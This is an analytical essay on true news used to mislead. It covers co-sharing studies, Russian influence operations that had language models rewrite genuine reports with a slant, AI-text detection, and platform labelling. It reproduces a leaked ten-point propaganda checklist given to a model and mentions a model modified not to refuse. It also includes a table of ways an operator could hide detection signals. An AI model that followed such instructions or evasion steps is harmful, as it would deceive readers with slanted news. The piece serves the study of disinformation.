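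The paper opens with the example of the *Post* headline, which eight users shared along with an anti-vaccine article from an unreliable outlet. But the *Post* published it a year after the period covered by the study's data, so those eight users can't come from the dataset the paper describes. The example illustrates the idea well, but it isn't one of the study's results.

### Who does what to whom

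The researchers expected co-shared articles to contain more of the "narratives" found in false news. They define a narrative as a statement of who does what to whom, and extracted them with an existing program called relatio, which works roughly like this:

1. It splits each text into sentences.
2. It finds who or what acts in each sentence, the verb, and who or what the action affects.
3. It groups different names for similar things, so that "Gardasil" and "flu vaccine" both become "vaccine". It leaves verbs alone, because grouping them could merge opposites such as "harm" and "help".
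4. It writes the result as a short label.

For example, an unreliable outlet claimed that vaccines maim or kill over 100,000 US children each year. The program reduced this sentence to "vaccine kill people".

Goel and colleagues collected about 27,000 labels from claims that fact-checkers had rated false and from the most frequent narratives in the "fake" articles. They called these "potentially misleading narratives" and counted them in each group of mainstream articles.

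| | Co-shared articles | Control articles |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially misleading narratives per article | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| Their share of all narratives in an article | 2.2% | 1.3% |

The difference is unlikely to be chance, since 17 of the 18 tests the researchers ran with different sets of outlets and narratives were significant. But it is small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for the second row. The researchers regard the control group's 1.3% as noise, the overlap to expect between any two collections of news. By that reasoning, about 60% of the matches in the co-shared articles are noise too.

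Partisanship could also explain the difference, if people on one side share both articles from unreliable outlets and mainstream articles that suit their views. Right-leaning articles did contain more of these narratives, but after the researchers adjusted for the partisanship of each article's audience, co-shared articles still had 1.24 times the odds of containing one. If 40% of control articles contained such a narrative, about 45% of comparable co-shared articles would. Partisanship therefore doesn't fully explain the difference, but a gap this small is little help in deciding whether a particular article is being misused.

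A more serious problem is that shared subject matter could explain much of the difference. Unreliable outlets write a lot about vaccines and voter fraud. Someone preoccupied with vaccines will probably share articles about them from all kinds of outlets, and those articles will describe many of the same people and actions. Goel and colleagues suggest that future work compare articles on the same topic, which would help test this explanation.

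### From shared links to misuse

A matching narrative doesn't show that an article misled anyone, or even that the narrative is false. For example, the label "russian hack dnc" appeared in co-shared articles but in no control article. The Mueller report found that Russians did hack the Democratic National Committee, and the label is in the collection because unreliable outlets wrote about the hack so often, sometimes to deny it.

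The program also discards context. It turned "The filing claims that Zostavax caused multiple people to develop shingles" into "vaccine cause shingle", which omits that this was only an allegation. Because it processes one sentence at a time, an article that states a false claim and refutes it in the next sentence will still match.

Co-sharing also doesn't reveal intent. The University of Maryland's *News Articles from Reputable Sources Can Be Reframed to Support Misleading Information* (2025) says that some users "deliberately repurpose credible journalism", but the scores show only that the same people posted links to both mainstream and "fake" articles. To check whether users were sharing mainstream articles to mock them, the researchers took 100 tweets by people who had shared at least five "fake" articles. Annotators judged only three to be critical of the mainstream article or outlet.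 Mockery is therefore an unlikely explanation, but people may still have shared an article because it interested them.

The wording of individual tweets is better evidence. One user with a history of sharing false stories about voter fraud posted an accurate report that a West Virginia mail carrier had pleaded guilty to attempted election fraud, with the comment "But but but this would never really happen!!!" The false claim in 2020 was that fraud was widespread enough to affect the election, and one guilty plea is no evidence of that. As with the ten burglary reports, the accurate report misleads readers who take the case as typical.

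Other users revived old articles. During the pandemic, people shared a 2017 article from the US broadcaster NPR, "Mutant Strains Of Polio Vaccine Now Cause More Paralysis Than Wild Polio", to argue against covid vaccines. One of them commented that a two-year-old article was "still relevant".

The researchers also examined nine co-shared articles from liberal outlets that contained narratives such as "vaccinated people spread virus". Three had headlines that could easily mislead, and two were old articles about other vaccines. The remaining four didn't seem obviously useful for misleading anyone. A person reading the articles therefore found a plausible route to misuse in only five of the nine, even though they had been selected by both co-sharing and narrative. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that the method is better at finding articles for journalists to check than at determining which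 ones are misused.

The results also depend on the list of unreliable outlets. Goel and colleagues chose outlets that regularly publish false content, so one that misleads only by selecting true facts would count as reliable. If its followers shared nothing from the listed outlets, their favourite articles would get no co-sharing score. The method can find true stories that circulate with known sources of falsehood, but it would miss a propaganda campaign that used only true stories and attracted a separate audience.

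### Getting the data now

The calculation would still work, but independent researchers would struggle to repeat the study on X, formerly Twitter. The panel was built from a 10% sample of all tweets, which academics could obtain before 2022. X no longer has a free tier for collecting posts, and Archivarix's *X API v2 (official)* lists a price of $0.005 per post read. Goel and colleagues began with 14.6 million different links, so reading just one post for each would cost about $73,000, and co-sharing scores require every post that shares a link. Bluesky and Mastodon are cheaper to study, but heise online's *Usage-based instead of flat rate* notes that both are much smaller.

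The EU's Digital Services Act is another route, because it requires very large platforms to give qualified researchers access to public data. The European Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, partly for obstructing this access. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) reports that the Commission accepted X's revised plan in July 2026. X has six months to carry it out, according to *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE de transparência* (Executive Digest, 2026), so the results should be clearer in early 2027.

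The plan may not achieve much. Tech Policy Press' *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access* points out that X has agreed only to stop forbidding eligible researchers to scrape public data (copy it automatically from web pages). X could still block them by technical means. The law covers research on risks in the EU, as Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* explains, so a study of American voters might not qualify. A European version of the study would need some substitute for US voter records.

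Courts can order platforms to give researchers access to data in particular cases. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) describes a Berlin ruling that ordered X to give one organisation access without quotas before the Hungarian elections, but only until 30 June. X already holds the sharing data and could calculate the scores at any time.

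### Local news from the Internet Research Agency

Intent is easier to establish when investigators know who runs the accounts. The Internet Research Agency, a Kremlin-linked company in St Petersburg, ran thousands of accounts that posed as Americans or American news outlets. Twitter identified them and published their tweets. *Your Friendly Neighborhood Troll* (Yin, Roscher and colleagues, 2018) studied 209,000 links that 556 of these accounts posted between January and November 2016.

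| Links to | Agency accounts | Politically engaged users | Random users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news | 30% | 1.9% | 0.33% |
| National news | 11% | 13% | 1.4% |
| "Junk news" | 6% | 4% | 0.4% |

The agency linked to real local news five times as often as to junk news. The list used to define junk news covers bias and clickbait as well as false news, and it includes WikiLeaks, which published genuine hacked emails.

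The agency shared 50% more junk news than people who had tweeted about Donald Trump or Hillary Clinton at least twice. The report calls these people "typical" users, but compared with random users, the agency shared 15 times as much junk news and about 90 times as much local news. Of the 556 accounts, 258 (46%) shared both kinds, although the report says more than half did.

Twenty-seven accounts, with names like KansasDailyNews, posted 80% of the local links, mostly using automatic posting tools. Even without them, local news made up at least 8% of the agency's links, four times the share among politically engaged users. Links from those 27 accounts averaged only half a like each, and Yin and colleagues suggest that the accounts may have been building a reputation for later use. If so, the deception at that stage was about who was posting the news, since KansasDailyNews mostly linked to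 genuine stories from Kansas outlets.

Another 22 accounts posed as partisans and shared far fewer local stories, but those on the right averaged 19 likes per link and those on the left 25. According to Bonneau, Yin and colleagues (2018) in *What's the strategy of Russia's Internet trolls?*, the supposed conservatives concentrated on crimes by minorities, and the supposed left-wingers, most of whom posed as black Americans, on police brutality and crimes against minorities. The left-wing accounts also used more than half of the local outlets that the right-wing accounts used, so the agency could support two opposing pictures of the country with accurate stories from the same newsrooms.

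Co-sharing analysis would have caught only part of this. Goel and colleagues' panel excludes fake accounts because each member had to match a real voter. If researchers added the agency's accounts, the 258 that shared both junk and local news could connect the two in the graph, but another 54 that shared local news and no junk could not. Checking the articles those 54 shared wouldn't have exposed them either, because local journalists had written the articles for ordinary readers.

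## Real news rewritten by AI: DCWeekly and CopyCop

The Internet Research Agency linked to local journalism without changing it. A later Russian operation had language models rewrite genuine news reports, keeping the events but changing the slant. One of its websites, DCWeekly, posed as an American news outlet and credited its articles to invented journalists. In December 2023, the BBC and researchers at Clemson University revealed who was behind it. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after it began to use AI.

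### How DCWeekly changed in September 2023

Wack and colleagues downloaded nearly everything DCWeekly had posted and analysed 22,889 articles from April to November 2023. Until 20 September, the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the partisan American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. At most, it replaced the source's name with its own.

After that date, searches for its sentences found no matches, but many of its stories still had the same facts, people, quotations and pictures as a story another outlet had published that day. One article from the first day of the change contained the notice "This article has been generated using OpenAI's GPT-3 language model". These clues leave little doubt that a model was rewriting other outlets' news.

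Notes that the model left in other articles show what slant the operators wanted. One described a cynical tone towards the US government and NATO, and another described the text as favouring Republicans over Democrats. The operators also had a model score possible source articles for importance, and it gave a score of 75 to a Fox News report about alleged abuses at the US tax agency. If the operators then published the highest-scoring articles, as Wack and colleagues presume, AI helped them select true stories as well as reword them.

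Insikt Group's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024) describes a related site where more than 90 articles contained the same leftover prompt, an instruction to take "a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration" and side with working-class French people. The original reports came from the French outlets La Croix and TV5Monde.

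Suppose one of these outlets reports that France will give Ukraine €200 million. A model with that prompt might write, "While working families struggle with their bills, Macron's government is handing Ukraine €200 million." A fact-checker could confirm the sum and find many families struggling with bills. But the rewrite also implies, without stating it, that Ukraine is getting those families' money, which the original report didn't suggest.

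### Output, range of topics and persuasiveness

After adopting AI, DCWeekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as it had in the busier part of the earlier period. The site had slowed down in the two months before the switch, so comparing against those months would have exaggerated the increase.

Copying an article takes less work than rewriting it, so it isn't obvious why AI would raise output. Wack and colleagues suggest that AI saved time at several steps, including scoring and selecting articles. They acknowledge that other changes inside the operation may also have contributed.

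To measure the range of topics, they used a program that treats each article as a mixture of 28 topics. They then calculated the entropy of each mixture, where pᵢ is the share of topic i:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, which they interpret as greater diversity. But this average measures how much individual articles mix topics. A site with 28 articles, each entirely about a different topic, would score zero. A site where every article was half about Ukraine and half about inflation would score 0.69 (using natural logarithms), despite covering only two topics.

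The wider range of sources is better evidence that coverage broadened. Before the change, DCWeekly relied on a few partisan outlets. With AI, it could also translate Russian state media and add a partisan tone to mainstream reports that lacked one. The site's emphasis also shifted toward guns and crime. A second program scored how clearly each article concerned a given subject, and between June and October the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.69 for guns and from 0.61 to 0.83 for crime. Both scores still rose after the researchers accounted for coverage of Ukraine and Israel.

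Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults to test how persuasive DCWeekly's articles about the war in Ukraine were, using ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets made people more likely to agree with an article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't significant, and respondents found the website equally credible in both periods.

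So rewriting by AI did not noticeably weaken the propaganda. But the survey doesn't show how much the added slant persuaded anyone, because the older articles were already partisan. To measure that, researchers would have to show some people a rewritten article and others the report it came from.

### The ten-point checklist

DCWeekly shared technical infrastructure with a network of imitation news sites that Insikt Group, the research team of the security company Recorded Future, calls CopyCop. The operation is also called Storm-1516, though some researchers use that name for the wider campaign and "CopyCop" for the websites. Insikt Group's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025) counts more than 300 sites created that year. Insikt Group thinks John Mark Dougan, an American living in Moscow, very likely runs them with support from Russian military intelligence.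 In 2024, Dougan said he owned several of the earlier sites but denied that they were part of a Russian operation.

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) presents PROPAGIA, a corpus of 2,646 French articles published on 84 of the sites between December 2024 and December 2025. A language model found traces of AI generation in articles from 50 of these 84 sites.

It flagged 238 articles, or 9% of the corpus. Of these, 115 contained the writing model's comments on its task, 81 contained its claims to be an expert, often with over 30 years of experience, and 42 contained stray English. Nobody checked these counts against human judgements, and some traces are ambiguous. One of the English examples, an invitation to subscribe to new posts by email, could have come from the website's software.

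The most revealing trace was a checklist at the top of one article, in which the model reported how it had followed ten instructions:

1. Extract the main text of the source article.
2. Rewrite it in French.
3. Make it different, but keep its essence and the people in it.
4. Don't mention other media.
5. Condemn President Macron.
6. Condemn Ukraine's President Zelensky.
7. Condemn Ukraine's military leaders.
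8. Focus on France's economic problems, if the source mentions them.
9. Write positively about Vladimir Putin.
10. Don't write about people whom the source doesn't mention.

The first three instructions keep the story, and most of the others add politics to it. The instructions conflict when a source article mentions none of the four political targets, because a model can't condemn or praise them without breaking the tenth instruction.

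Another article in the corpus shows the likely effect. It reports thefts of expensive bicycles, then accuses Macron's government of worsening an already critical economic situation by ignoring them. The thefts may well have happened, and a claim-verification program could check whether they did. It could check little in the accusation beyond whether the government had done anything about bicycle theft.

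The model's checklist is not a fully reliable description of the article beneath it. It lists a direct condemnation of Macron among the model's additions and quotes the words "we firmly oppose", but in the article those words introduce a criticism of conspiracy theories, and Macron's name never appears. The article does contain the praise of Putin and some rather mild criticisms of Zelensky and the Ukrainian military.

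The article is also a poor example of propaganda from true facts, because its source apparently already contained the unproven allegation that intelligence agencies had run a global network through Jeffrey Epstein and Ghislaine Maxwell. A rewrite that keeps the "essence" of such a source keeps that allegation too. Icard and colleagues also say the leaked comments confirm that the operators applied fixed instructions systematically, but they found the complete list of instructions in only one article.

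### Scoring vagueness and subjectivity

Icard and colleagues compared the corpus with 2,385 articles on similar subjects from 12 mainstream French sources.

| Measure | Mainstream articles | CopyCop articles |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation score | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles that share more than half their sentences with another | 2.5% | 10% |

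The quotation score is the share of sentences that contain a quotation, which a program identifies by its quotation marks. It is a rough measure of sourcing because it also counts scare quotes, such as those around "deep state" in the Epstein article, but a threefold difference is still large. The instruction not to mention other media may explain part of the difference, though a model could follow it and still quote a minister.

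The other two scores come from VAGO, a program with lists of vague words. Faye, Icard and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing propaganda*, give examples of its four types: general words ("some"), approximate words ("about"), words of degree ("old", "many") and words that combine several standards ("good", "effective"). The last two types also count as subjective, because people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether a library is old or good. For a single sentence:

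vagueness = vague words of all four types ÷ all words

subjectivity = subjective words ÷ all words

objectivity = factual markers ÷ (factual markers + subjective markers)

Factual markers are names, dates and numbers, together with the general and approximate words. Subjective markers are the subjective words plus first-person words such as "we" and "our". Here is how the formulas would treat three sentences about a council that really did close two libraries in March:

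| Sentence | Vagueness | Objectivity |
|---|---|---|
| "The council closed two libraries in March." | 0/7 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 |
| "The council closed two good old libraries in March." | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| "The council closed seven libraries in May." | 0/7 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 |

The third sentence is false but gets a perfect objectivity score, because VAGO counts the number and the date without checking them. It would also give the first sentence a perfect score if the council had opened three libraries that month and the newspaper had left them out. (The subjectivity averages of 0.48 and 0.54 can't be shares of words, since nearly half the words in a newspaper aren't subjective, so the scores for whole articles must involve some other step.)

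VAGO's scores match human judgements only loosely. Faye and colleagues had six people label 95 French articles, half of them from propaganda sites. VAGO's opinion score had a correlation of 0.38 with the label "subjective" and 0.17 with the label "propaganda". Its vagueness score didn't correlate significantly with the label "vague", perhaps because the annotators looked for a lack of detail, while VAGO's list is mostly adjectives.

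CopyCop's articles were less objective than the mainstream ones in 19 of 20 topics, so a different choice of subjects doesn't explain the gap. The exception was the Epstein scandal, the topic of the article with the checklist. CopyCop's articles were also more negative, and one of the three programs that tracked sentiment through the text detected increasing negativity towards the end. That pattern would fit a model that reports an event and then adds a political conclusion.

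Icard and colleagues acknowledge that the two collections differ in several ways at once, since they compare propaganda probably written by AI with mainstream journalism written by people. The leaked instructions make it more plausible that the operators caused some of the differences, but separating the effect of the instructions from a language model's ordinary style would require a comparison with honest news written by AI.

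### Invented stories among the real ones

CopyCop also publishes fabricated stories. In April 2024, an imitation newspaper called the London Crier claimed that Zelensky had bought Highgrove House, a former residence of King Charles, for £20 million. One social media post sharing the story got more than 250,000 views in a day.

The rewritten news gives these fabricated stories a believable setting. Of 35 sites aimed at Americans that Insikt Group found in 2025, only six had carried the network's own stories or appeared on social media. The other 29 only republished news from elsewhere, and the analysts expect the operators to hold such sites in reserve until they need them. A fact-checker who sampled articles from one of those 29 might find nothing false.

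The style does not necessarily change when a story is invented. An "exclusive" about Russian plans for a massive attack on Ukraine, supposedly based on leaked NATO intelligence, ended with a model-generated note describing its tone as "objective and factual".

Icard and colleagues don't estimate how many of their 2,646 articles are fabricated. They also say they did not evaluate faithfulness to the source, so their study can't show how often the model kept the facts. Wack and colleagues found matching facts and quotations in DCWeekly's stories, but they used the matches to trace sources and published no error rate. A model can introduce mistakes even when instructed to preserve the story. Researchers could measure how often this happens by pairing rewritten articles with their sources and recording every fact that the model kept, changed, dropped or added.

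### Machine authorship and falsehood

A program that recognises AI text might help find these articles, but it doesn't work for detecting falsehood. *The Limitations of Stylometry for Detecting Machine-Generated Fake News* (Schuster, Shah and colleagues, 2019) showed why in two main tests with Grover, a language model built to write and detect fabricated news.

For the first, Grover answered questions about CNN articles. People labelled its answers true or false, and the researchers trained a version of Grover to tell the true ones from the false. For the second, they altered *New York Times* articles by deleting a "not" or "no" in one place and adding one in another. An altered article might say that Betsy DeVos knew the difference between two basic education terms, when the original reported that she didn't.

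They also tested whether the detector could recognise machine authorship, ignoring truth.

| Task | F1 |
|---|---|
| Recognise an article to which a model added one sentence | 0.94 |
| Tell Grover's answers from human-written ones | 0.83 |
| Tell Grover's false answers from its true ones | 0.71 |
| Recognise an article with two altered negations | 0.53 |

The middle two rows are the fairest comparison because they involve the same kind of text. Even the 0.71 accuracy is inflated, because false answers tended to be longer. On answers of up to ten words, accuracy fell to 0.62, where guessing would score about 0.5. Results on the negation test were close to guessing.

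Schuster and colleagues conclude that a model writes in much the same style whether its statements are true or false. A volunteer who judged the answers without help had an F1 of 0.68, about the same as the detector, while another who could look things up scored 0.84. Two volunteers are too few for a precise comparison, but outside evidence would plausibly help more than a closer study of the wording.

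Later work found that detectors can also make the opposite error, treating AI style as a sign of falsehood. Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, trained detectors on true and false articles by people and false articles by ChatGPT. On one dataset, a detector correctly labeled 81% of true articles written by people as true, but only 24% of true articles that ChatGPT had paraphrased. It had learned to associate AI style with falsehood because every machine-written article in its training data was false.

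Adding true paraphrases to the training data raised the figure from 24% to 91%. This fixes an unfair bias, but the detector may not have learned to recognise truth. ChatGPT wrote the false articles from a headline and a short description, and the true ones from complete articles, so the detector could have learned to tell those two methods apart. CopyCop's method resembles the second, so the corrected detector might be more likely to label CopyCop's rewritten news as true.

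*Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering* (2025) examined the reverse case, false news that a model had paraphrased. On COVID-19 stories, all 17 detectors did best on the human-written originals. On a second dataset, detectors found false news more easily after GPT or Llama had paraphrased it than in its original form, but they struggled with paraphrases by another model, Pegasus.

Honest newsrooms now use AI too. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska et al., 2025) used a commercial detector on 186,507 articles from American newspapers, and the detector classified 9% as partly or wholly AI-generated. Some of the researchers work for the company that sells the detector, though other studies have also found that it rarely flags human writing.

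That makes detecting AI text almost useless for finding propaganda. Suppose 100 of 100,000 articles are AI-written propaganda, and newspapers used AI for 9% of the rest. A perfect detector of AI text would flag all 100 and another 8,991, so only about 1% of the flagged articles would be propaganda.

An AI flag could still help an editor choose which articles to check for errors. Russell and colleagues found invented or unsupported claims in 41% of the articles classed as fully AI-generated, and AI-flagged articles were 8.2 times as likely to contain them as articles classed as human-written. These errors are usually accidental, unlike a slant that someone asked for.

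Even when all the writers are AIs, most of what they write need not be propaganda. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (Jose, Nair and Greenstadt, 2026) studied 673,127 posts on a social network for AI agents. A language model labelled 6.3% of the posts propaganda and 1% political propaganda. Some of the "agents" may have been people, but probably too few to change this conclusion.

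Some tools still combine the two questions. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (2026) describes a program that shows users how likely a text is to be machine-generated, as a sign of its credibility. Its developers rightly distinguish malicious text from machine translation and grammar correction, and write that their classifier focuses on the former. Schuster and colleagues' results make it doubtful that a classifier could tell them apart by style.

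A detector's result can be unreliable even as evidence of authorship. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) tested detection in Russian and found that changing only a text's formatting could reverse the result. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), Loth, Kappes and Pahl asked 1,054 people to judge news texts and found that they couldn't reliably tell AI writing from human writing either.

### What a more careful operator could hide

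Insikt Group attributes many of CopyCop's mistakes to its choice of model. The operators seem to run versions of Meta's Llama 3 on their own servers, modified not to refuse requests. This modification can also make a model worse at following instructions, so it adds unwanted comments. A better model would probably add fewer, and a simple search for phrases such as "please note" would catch many of the rest before publication.

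Most of the other signals are just as easy to remove:

| Signal | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Sentences repeated between articles | Compare each new article with the old ones |
| Few quotations | Tell the model to keep them, as in DCWeekly's stories |
| Vague, subjective or negative wording | Ask for a sober tone with names, dates and figures |
| The source's photographs | Use different pictures |
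| A new article every hour | Publish at irregular times |

Signs of machine authorship might be harder to erase, but an operator hardly needs to when ordinary newspapers show them too.

The direction of the changes is much harder to hide, because the campaign needs the rewritten articles to turn readers against Macron and Zelensky, however polite their tone. One such article looks like an opinion, but comparing several hundred with their sources could show that the additions and omissions nearly always help the same government. Nobody has yet done this for CopyCop, and an operator could make the comparison difficult by combining several sources in each article. A consistent slant would still not identify who ran the site, since an honest partisan newspaper may also edit agency reports in a consistent direction. Investigators need evidence such as shared servers, registration details and payments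 to identify the operator.

The fabricated stories could also still be fact-checked, but an operator could leave them out. It could even stop rewriting and reprint only genuine reports that already suit its purpose. Comparing these with the originals would show no changes, because the operator would only have chosen which articles to run.

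## Platform labels for missing context, and who decides what misleads

An operator that only reprints genuine reports posts nothing false for a social media platform to act on, but two large systems allow labels on accurate posts that mislead. Since 2020, professional fact-checkers have been able to rate posts on Facebook and Instagram as "missing context". On X, volunteers can attach a note to such posts.

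### Meta's "missing context" rating

Meta, Facebook's parent company, pays independent organisations to check posts. In August 2020, Facebook introduced a new rating for posts that are missing context (Poynter, 2020). Its example was a video clip that cut an official's "I would support this initiative if ..." down to "I support this initiative", using the official's own words but removing the condition.

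The current definition, in Meta's *Content ratings fact-checkers use*, is content that "implies a false claim without directly stating it". The main alternatives are:

| Rating | What it covers | One of Meta's examples |
|---|---|---|
| False | Content with no basis in fact | A real photo of an undamaged town, taken before the incident it supposedly follows |
| Altered | Misleadingly edited or synthetic media | A clip that removes "not" from "I will not do X" |
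| Partly false | Some factual errors, or true and false claims together | A post that miscalculates the cost of a government programme |
| Missing context | An implied false claim | A post that uses a study's data selectively to imply a conclusion the study didn't reach |

The definition is narrower than the name suggests, since a post that leaves out a great deal qualifies only if the fact-checker can identify a false claim that it implies. The *Washington Post* headline about vaccinated people and covid deaths would qualify when someone shared it with the caption that the jab was "pointless". The *Tribune*'s headline about the Miami doctor is harder to classify. Meta's examples include correlations that imply a cause, but only if the causal effect is "verifiably false", and the medical examiner couldn't say whether the vaccine had played a role. None of the ten burglary reports would qualify,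 since no single report implies anything about the other 190 burglaries.

The guidelines also exempt authentic clips of politicians speaking. If the official in Facebook's original example was a politician, that clip might no longer qualify for the label.

Meta shows false, altered and partly false posts to fewer people, according to its *Fact-Checked Misinformation*. It generally labels posts that lack context but doesn't limit their distribution. Meta says its fact-checking programme focuses on clear hoaxes, and the fact-checkers give priority to provably false claims. Misleading true stories therefore got a milder response and probably less attention from fact-checkers, although Allen, Watts and Rand estimated that unflagged vaccine stories did 46 times as much harm as flagged ones.

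### Fact-checking at Meta since January 2025

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end the programme in the United States, saying that fact-checkers were politically biased and had contributed to "censorship". In the Michigan Public report, fact-checkers replied that Meta, not they, decided what happened to posts. Maarten Schenk of the fact-checking organisation Lead Stories was surprised that anyone could regard adding information as censorship. His reply is strongest for the missing-context rating, because Meta generally did no more than add information to posts with that rating.

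The programme has continued outside the United States. The news site Indicator reported in January 2026 that Meta had renewed many contracts until the end of the year, often for much less money. On 9 September, Meta began testing its replacement, Community Notes, in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company will publish notes there and move away from fact-checking once it is confident that the feature works, and nothing changes in other countries for now. The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026) reports that Meta gave no timeline. The Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, objected that notes can't replace fact-checking and often rely on it.

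The switch mattered less in the US for accurate but misleading posts than for false ones. A note doesn't reduce a post's reach, and the missing-context rating generally didn't either. Contributors can add notes to politicians' posts, which fact-checkers could not rate, but not to advertisements, which fact-checkers could rate.

The larger change is probably in how many posts get a label. Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, compares about 50,000 notes published in the first year and a half of the US programme with 49.34 million items that carried a fact-check label in the EU in 2025. Mündges coordinates a European network of fact-checkers, so he has an interest in the survival of the fact-checking programme. The two figures also count different things, since the EU figure includes every copy of a post that software matched to an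 existing fact-check, while the US figure counts only notes. He thinks this matching is the most likely reason for the gap, and writes that each copy needs its own note. Meta's rules now let a note spread to nearly identical posts in the same app, but only if enough contributors agree. Neither figure shows how many labels concerned missing context.

### How X decides which notes to show

Twitter launched Community Notes in January 2021 under the name Birdwatch. A contributor who considers a post misleading writes a note and ticks one or more reasons. The form described in *Birdwatch* (2022) offered seven reasons, including "It is a misrepresentation or missing important context".

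*Community-Based Fact-Checking on Twitter's Birdwatch Platform* (2021) counted the reasons contributors gave for calling posts misleading in the pilot's early data. Missing context accounted for 30%, almost as much as factual errors at 32%, and unverified claims presented as facts accounted for 26%. But the missing-context checkbox also covers misrepresentation, so the 30% must include some posts that were simply wrong. The data also date from before X opened the programme to far more people.

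Other contributors then rate the note, and X displays it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The "bridging" algorithm estimates this from past ratings. In simplified form:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

Only the note's helpfulness counts towards displaying it. Suppose 80 raters belong to one political camp and 20 to the other. All of the 80 and none of the 20 approve of note A, while 60% of each camp approve of note B. Note A has more approval overall, 80% against 60%, but the algorithm attributes much of its support to the raters' viewpoint. If a note's score were the average of the two camps' approval rates, A would get 0.5 and B would get 0.6.

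This should make missing context harder to label than a factual error. If a post gets a date wrong, political opponents may both accept a correction from a reliable source. To agree that context is missing, they also have to agree on what the post implies and whether the missing fact changes that implication, and they often won't.

X and Meta display few of the community notes that users write. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.6 million notes from the first four years of X's program. X displayed 8.3% of them, after an average delay of 26 hours. On Meta's platforms the share was 6% in September 2025, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*. There seem to be no published display rates specifically for notes about missing context, though X releases the data needed to calculate them.

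Evidence on whether contributors agree about what misleads is mixed. *Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (2022) found that Birdwatch users agreed enough to reach a verdict on the vast majority of tweets. It also examined 209 notes that called a tweet misleading after professional fact-checkers had rated it credible. The most common reason for the disagreement was that the tweet made several claims and the two groups had checked different ones. Mohammadi and colleagues review later work in which contributors' party allegiance often predicted their judgements better than the content did. They also cite the Center for Countering Digital Hate's finding that 74% of accurate notes about the 2024 US election never appeared.

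### Notes under accurate posts

*Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) is the closest available look at notes on accurate posts. The researchers collected 29,294 posts that people had asked Grok, X's AI assistant, to verify in January and February 2026, and used Grok's verdicts to measure accuracy. X displayed notes under 968 of the posts. Grok had judged 152 of these true, and X displayed 171 notes under them. The researchers used Claude to sort the notes by type of objection.

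| Objection | Notes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The central claim is false | 98 | 57% |
| The facts stand, but the framing or implication misleads | 35 | 20% |
| Context is missing | 11 | 6% |
| The claim was accurate but is now out of date | 10 | 6% |
| A minor detail is wrong | 8 | 5% |
| Other or unclassified | 9 | 5% |

Only 46 notes objected to framing or missing context, so they covered at most 5% of the 968 posts. That figure probably understates how often X labels accurate but misleading posts, because Grok gave about 170 of the posts a mixed verdict or none, and a misleading but accurate post could easily get a mixed one. The classification is also uncertain, because no person checked Claude's work and some of the 98 notes may have been right that the post was false.

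Raters were more divided over notes criticising posts that Grok judged true. These notes received more ratings than notes on false posts (a median of 79 against 45), but a smaller share of the ratings were "helpful" (48% against 55%). This fits the idea that people find it harder to agree on context than on errors. But many of these notes disputed the facts of apparently accurate posts, and raters may have marked the notes down for being wrong.

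Professional fact-checkers disagree too. Wack and Warren cite a study in which three of them rated 188 posts as true, false or uncertain and agreed only 59% of the time.

X's rules also favor a post's critics over its defenders, because X never shows the public notes that defend a post. Contributors wrote 2,981 such notes in the sample, and raters found them helpful more often than critical notes. If contributors wrongly decide that an accurate post lacks context, its defenders can vote the note down but can't publish a reply in the same place.

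### The EU's focus on conduct

The EU's diplomatic service, the European External Action Service, largely avoids judging what a post implies. It defines "foreign information manipulation and interference" as a pattern of intentional, coordinated and manipulative behaviour that threatens or could harm political processes and values. States, other organisations or their proxies may be responsible. The behaviour is mostly legal, and the definition does not require a false statement.

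The three approaches would treat the same material differently:

| Case | Meta's rating | X's notes | EU concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| KansasDailyNews, a Russian-run account, links to a genuine local story | No label, because the story implies nothing false | A note only if contributors learn who runs the account | Covered |
| A sincere opponent of vaccines shares the *Post* headline as proof that the jab is pointless | Covered | A note if opposing raters agree | Not covered |
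| A domestic newspaper reports only burglaries with foreign suspects | No label on individual reports | Notes possible, but each needs the police figures | Not covered |

The EU concept suits CopyCop's reserve websites, which may contain nothing but rewritten news, because the deception lies in who runs the sites. Officials can apply it without settling an argument about Macron's economic policy, but they need evidence such as server records or payments, which ordinary users and fact-checkers rarely have. Officials also have to judge what threatens a society's values, and they may be more likely to see a threat in foreign opinions they dislike.

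### Whether a misleading truth is misinformation

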